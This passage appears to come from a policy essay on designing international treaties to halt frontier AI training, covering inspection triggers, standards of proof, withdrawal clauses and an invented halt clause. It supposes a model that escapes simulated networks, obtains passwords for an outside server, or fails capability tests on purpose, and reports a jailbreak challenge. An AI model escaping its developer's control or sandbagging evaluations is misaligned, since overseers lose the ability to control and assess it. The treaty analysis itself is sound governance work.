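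Neither inspection rule has had a real test. The test ban is not in force, and as of July 2025, 28 years after its treaty took effect, the OPCW had never received a request for a challenge inspection (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). Its members have asked for improvised missions instead. When the United States led missile strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018, the arms control specialist Paul Walker asked why the United States hadn't requested an inspection if it knew so much about the sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses this question.

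One possible reason is that a challenge is risky for the accuser. Inspectors might find nothing and appear to clear the accused, and the council can consider charging a state that abuses the procedure for part of the inspection. A low threshold is of little use if no government wants to make the request. Drafters of a halt treaty could avoid this problem by letting the inspectorate open a case itself.

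Members may also be reluctant to vote against each other. The test ban's preparatory body usually decides by consensus. According to PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020), the body went 24 years before making its first controversial decision by a two-thirds majority, on whether countries with unpaid dues could vote in an election.

### More proof for a longer halt

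A drafter can also require stronger evidence for more severe consequences, as national legal systems do. A halt treaty could allow a short pause on weak evidence but require stronger evidence for a long one.

Negotiators considered similar ideas for the test ban. The United States proposed phased inspections that would become more intrusive if earlier phases did not resolve the suspicion. France suggested weighting data from the international monitoring system differently from information gathered by a country's own satellites and sensors. Australia wanted a different voting procedure for requests based only on such national information. China said it would not accept any inspection triggered by national information.

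The final treaty allowed both kinds of technical information under the same voting rule, provided states obtained the national kind lawfully. It also kept some of the phases. Inspectors must report within 25 days and then continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. Drilling requires a separate majority vote of 26, four fewer than starting the inspection, even though drilling is more intrusive.

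Graded standards could help with the reluctant state in the earlier example, which considered a needless halt four times as bad as a missed danger and wanted 80 percent certainty. Suppose the 4 is the cost of a 180-day halt, and a shorter halt costs proportionately less. The same threshold formula then gives:

| Length of halt | Cost if needless | State's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 4 | 80% |
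| 45 days | 1 | 50% |
| 14 days | 0.31 | 24% |

A state that would refuse to stop training for six months at 50 percent might agree to stop for six weeks. It would be agreeing to interrupt its training on imperfect evidence, but only for a limited time.

The calculation favors short halts because it assumes they avert as much harm as long ones. If a 45-day halt averts only half as much, the state's threshold for it rises from 50 to 67 percent. A short halt mainly delays a danger unless inspectors use the time to learn more, so the treaty would have to give them access to the model during it.

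A hostile government could also request one short pause after another until they added up to a long one. The treaty could require new evidence for each pause, but governments would then argue about what counted as new. They would also have to negotiate several standards instead of one, which might not be a drawback because it gives them more to trade. One side could accept weak proof for the short pause in return for strong proof for the long one.

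### Making the developer prove safety

Reversing the burden of proof would solve a different problem, which is that developers know the most about their models and can withhold evidence. If they had to prove their models safe, withholding evidence would hurt their own case.

Some dangerous industries already use what Scholefield and colleagues call a "safety case", a structured argument in which a developer identifies what could go wrong and shows that the risk stays below a limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for reactors is a less than one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Engineers can estimate that chance partly from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a frontier model will try to escape.

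Tests of AI models can rule out some dangers better than they can prove them. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarize, thinks a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well but be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. This asymmetry would favour putting the burden of proof on developers, whose models would only have to fail the tests. But nobody can foresee every dangerous ability, and a model might fail on purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute says tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

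Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives an example of how a test result might make an AI system look safer than it is. Researchers invited people to trick a system into giving harmful answers to ten test questions. After about 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. An inspectorate that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have approved the system too early.

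A reluctant state would give up the most under this alternative, because its frontier training would stop by default and resume only with others' permission. A strict standard could make the halt permanent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder version. A state under a challenge inspection must make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance", but the treaty does not presume it guilty if the effort falls short. A halt treaty could similarly require developers to hand over models and test records, and let inspectors treat a refusal as evidence against them. The accuser would still have to prove danger, but would have much better evidence.

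### An exact standard with a way out

A government might accept an exact standard more easily if it knew it could leave. The treaty could expire after a few years, or let members withdraw after giving notice. Barbara Koremenos, in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states use fixed durations more often when the future is more uncertain, and the future of AI is extremely uncertain.

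Strict exit terms can attract signatories. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied 86 agreements and found longer notice periods where members had stronger incentives to cheat. In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) looked at 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. A long notice period makes it harder for a government to leave, but it also protects that government from a partner's sudden departure.

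Peacock and colleagues also found that states preferred withdrawal clauses similar to ones they had already signed. Drafters of a halt treaty may therefore want to copy the familiar "extraordinary events" clause from the ABM Treaty.

The right notice period for withdrawal depends partly on which states expect to grow stronger. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that such states will often demand either an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. The United States and China could each expect to gain on the other, and both would then ask for an easy exit.

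Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawing from an agreement to limit AI, because a country outside the agreement might suddenly start building a data centre large enough to catch up, and members would need to be free to respond before it was finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A four-month notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

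The notice period for withdrawal would also be too short for the invented halt clause. A government could give notice on the first day of a 180-day halt and resume training about two months before the halt was due to end. The state whose model had triggered the halt would have the strongest reason to do this.

The drafters could bar withdrawals from taking effect during a halt. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a comparable rule, which keeps a state bound if it is in an armed conflict when its 12 months' notice runs out, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. A state can also leave in defiance of the rules, as North Korea arguably did when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The UN and many members still dispute whether that withdrawal was valid.

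The possibility that a country may leave also reduces how much cooperation is worth agreeing to in the first place, according to the economic model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018). Governments might accept inspections but put off dismantling anything they would need if a rival left. An expiry date has a similar effect, because developers can spend the last year buying chips and preparing to train.

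### Signing now and specifying later

Governments can also sign a general agreement and negotiate the standard of proof afterwards. This commits a reluctant state to almost nothing at first, so the approach depends on the second negotiation succeeding.

The ozone treaties did both. The Vienna Convention, signed in March 1985, set general duties but no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, before researchers had firmly established what was causing the hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to freeze and then halve their use of the main chemicals. The protocol also lets a large majority of members deepen the cuts for everyone, so a single state can't block tighter limits. According to Finke, no state has withdrawn from either agreement.

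An attempt to add verification to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention failed. The convention had no inspectors to catch violations such as the Soviet weapons programme. In 1995 members began to negotiate a verification protocol, and by March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a full draft. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

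The two cases differed in several ways. A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, governments could count them in tonnes, and industry could develop substitutes. A biology laboratory, by contrast, may use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons. By 1987 the United States also wanted an ozone agreement, but by 2001 it did not want the biological protocol.

AI resembles both cases. Governments can count chips much as they count tonnes of a chemical, but evidence that a model is dangerous is more like evidence about what a laboratory intends. They might therefore agree on compute limits later but still fail to agree on a standard of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report a recommendation that a first agreement on AI should list the protocols that members expect to negotiate and set a timetable for them. A timetable would help, but the treaty also needs to set a consequence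 for missing the deadline. For example, it could provide that the balance of probabilities would apply if members hadn't agreed on a standard of proof within a year.

### When should a limit end?

Finke instead assumes that a limit on AI compute already applies to China and the NATO countries, and asks under what conditions they could safely raise it. None of the earlier treaties that the paper surveys specifies when its purpose has been achieved so that the whole treaty can end.

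A good condition should be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the risk has really fallen. It should also be verifiable, so that governments can tell whether someone has met it. These two aims generally conflict, because progress in safety research is hard to measure without ambiguity. Finke also considers how much sovereignty states would keep and whether similar conditions have worked before. The paper rates several options:

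| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

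No option is both highly accurate and easy to verify. If the condition is a period without incidents, which sounds objective, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition, but governments or experts would have to agree on how much progress is enough.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply for five years while a new organization worked out conditions for relaxing it. Members would then have to agree on those conditions or, failing that, either extend the agreement for two years or end it. The Vienna Convention postponed the restrictions, but AI develops too fast for that, so Finke would impose the limit first and postpone the conditions for relaxing it.

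The default rule also affects who can use a veto to get their way. If the agreement ends unless members renew it, a government that wants to resume training can reject every proposal until time runs out. If the limit continues until members agree to lift it, the most cautious government can keep it in place by withholding agreement. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide if unanimity looked too unlikely, which would weaken both vetoes but bring back the argument over who gets a vote.

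The paper ranks accuracy first, sovereignty second and verifiability third. But it also assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and a government loses its reputation only if others can tell that it has broken the rules. Verifiability may therefore deserve a higher rank, especially for a trigger for halting AI training, because rivals would have to agree within days that someone had met the condition.

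### One clause in three versions

The following versions of an invented trigger clause show how the choice of standard could matter. In each, the nine inspectors may vote whenever new evidence arrives, and training continues unless six of them vote for a finding.

The silent version has no standard of proof:

> If at least six inspectors find that a model can copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control, every Party shall within 72 hours stop all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for 180 days.

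The exact version names one:

> If at least six inspectors find it more likely than not that a model can copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control, every Party shall within 72 hours stop all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for 180 days. This standard applies no matter how serious the finding is. No withdrawal takes effect during a halt.

The graded version has three:

> If at least six inspectors find that the probability that a model can copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control is
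>
> (a) at least 25 percent, its developer shall within 72 hours stop training it for 14 days and give the inspectors a copy to test;
>
> (b) more than 50 percent, every Party shall within 72 hours stop all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for 45 days;
>
> (c) at least 80 percent, every Party shall within 72 hours stop all such runs for 180 days.
>
> Inspectors may not repeat a halt without new evidence. No withdrawal takes effect during a halt.

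Suppose the inspectors start with odds of 1 to 9, or a 10 percent probability, that a model can escape by copying itself. On day 5 they learn that it escaped from a simulated network in three of twenty attempts. They consider this result six times as likely if the model is dangerous, so the odds rise to 6 to 9, or 40 percent. The developer complains that the simulation had an unrealistic weakness. Testers fix it, and on day 25 they report that the model has escaped again. This result is three times as likely if the model is dangerous, which raises the probability to 67 percent. On day 80 the inspectors find that the model has obtained passwords for a real outside server. This is six times as likely if the model is dangerous, which raises the probability to 92 percent.

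All nine inspectors agree on these figures. But under the clause that sets no standard of proof, four think "more likely than not" is enough, and five want clear and convincing evidence, which they take to mean a probability of about 75 percent.

| Evidence | Silent | Exact | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5: 40% | No halt | No halt | Developer stops, days 8 to 22 |
| Day 25: 67% | Four votes, so no halt | Everyone stops, days 28 to 208 | Everyone stops, days 28 to 73 |
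| Day 80: 92% | Everyone should stop, days 83 to 263 | Halt already under way | Everyone stops, days 83 to 263 |

Under the silent clause, training halts 55 days later than under the exact one, even though the inspectors never disagree about the evidence. It may not halt even then, because a government with a valuable training run could still insist that so drastic a step requires conclusive proof.

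Suppose the discovery on day 80 had shown the model to be harmless. Nobody would have lost any training time under the silent clause. The exact clause would have stopped everyone for 52 days by then, with 128 more to go unless the parties agreed to end the halt early. The graded clause would have stopped one developer for 14 days and everyone for 45.

The graded clause has gaps, however. The developer can resume training on day 22, and everyone can on day 73, even though the evidence is no less worrying. Drafters could close the gaps by extending each halt until the inspectors voted again, but inspectors who wanted a longer halt could then get one by not voting.

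The reluctant state would probably reject the exact clause, which stops its training for six months at a probability well below its 80 percent threshold. It might accept the graded clause, whose steps are close to its own thresholds for halts of those lengths, if it believed the short halts would do enough good. The cautious state would get an early pause and a copy of the model to test. Both would still depend on the developer handing over that copy, so the drafters should add that the 14-day pause continues until it does.
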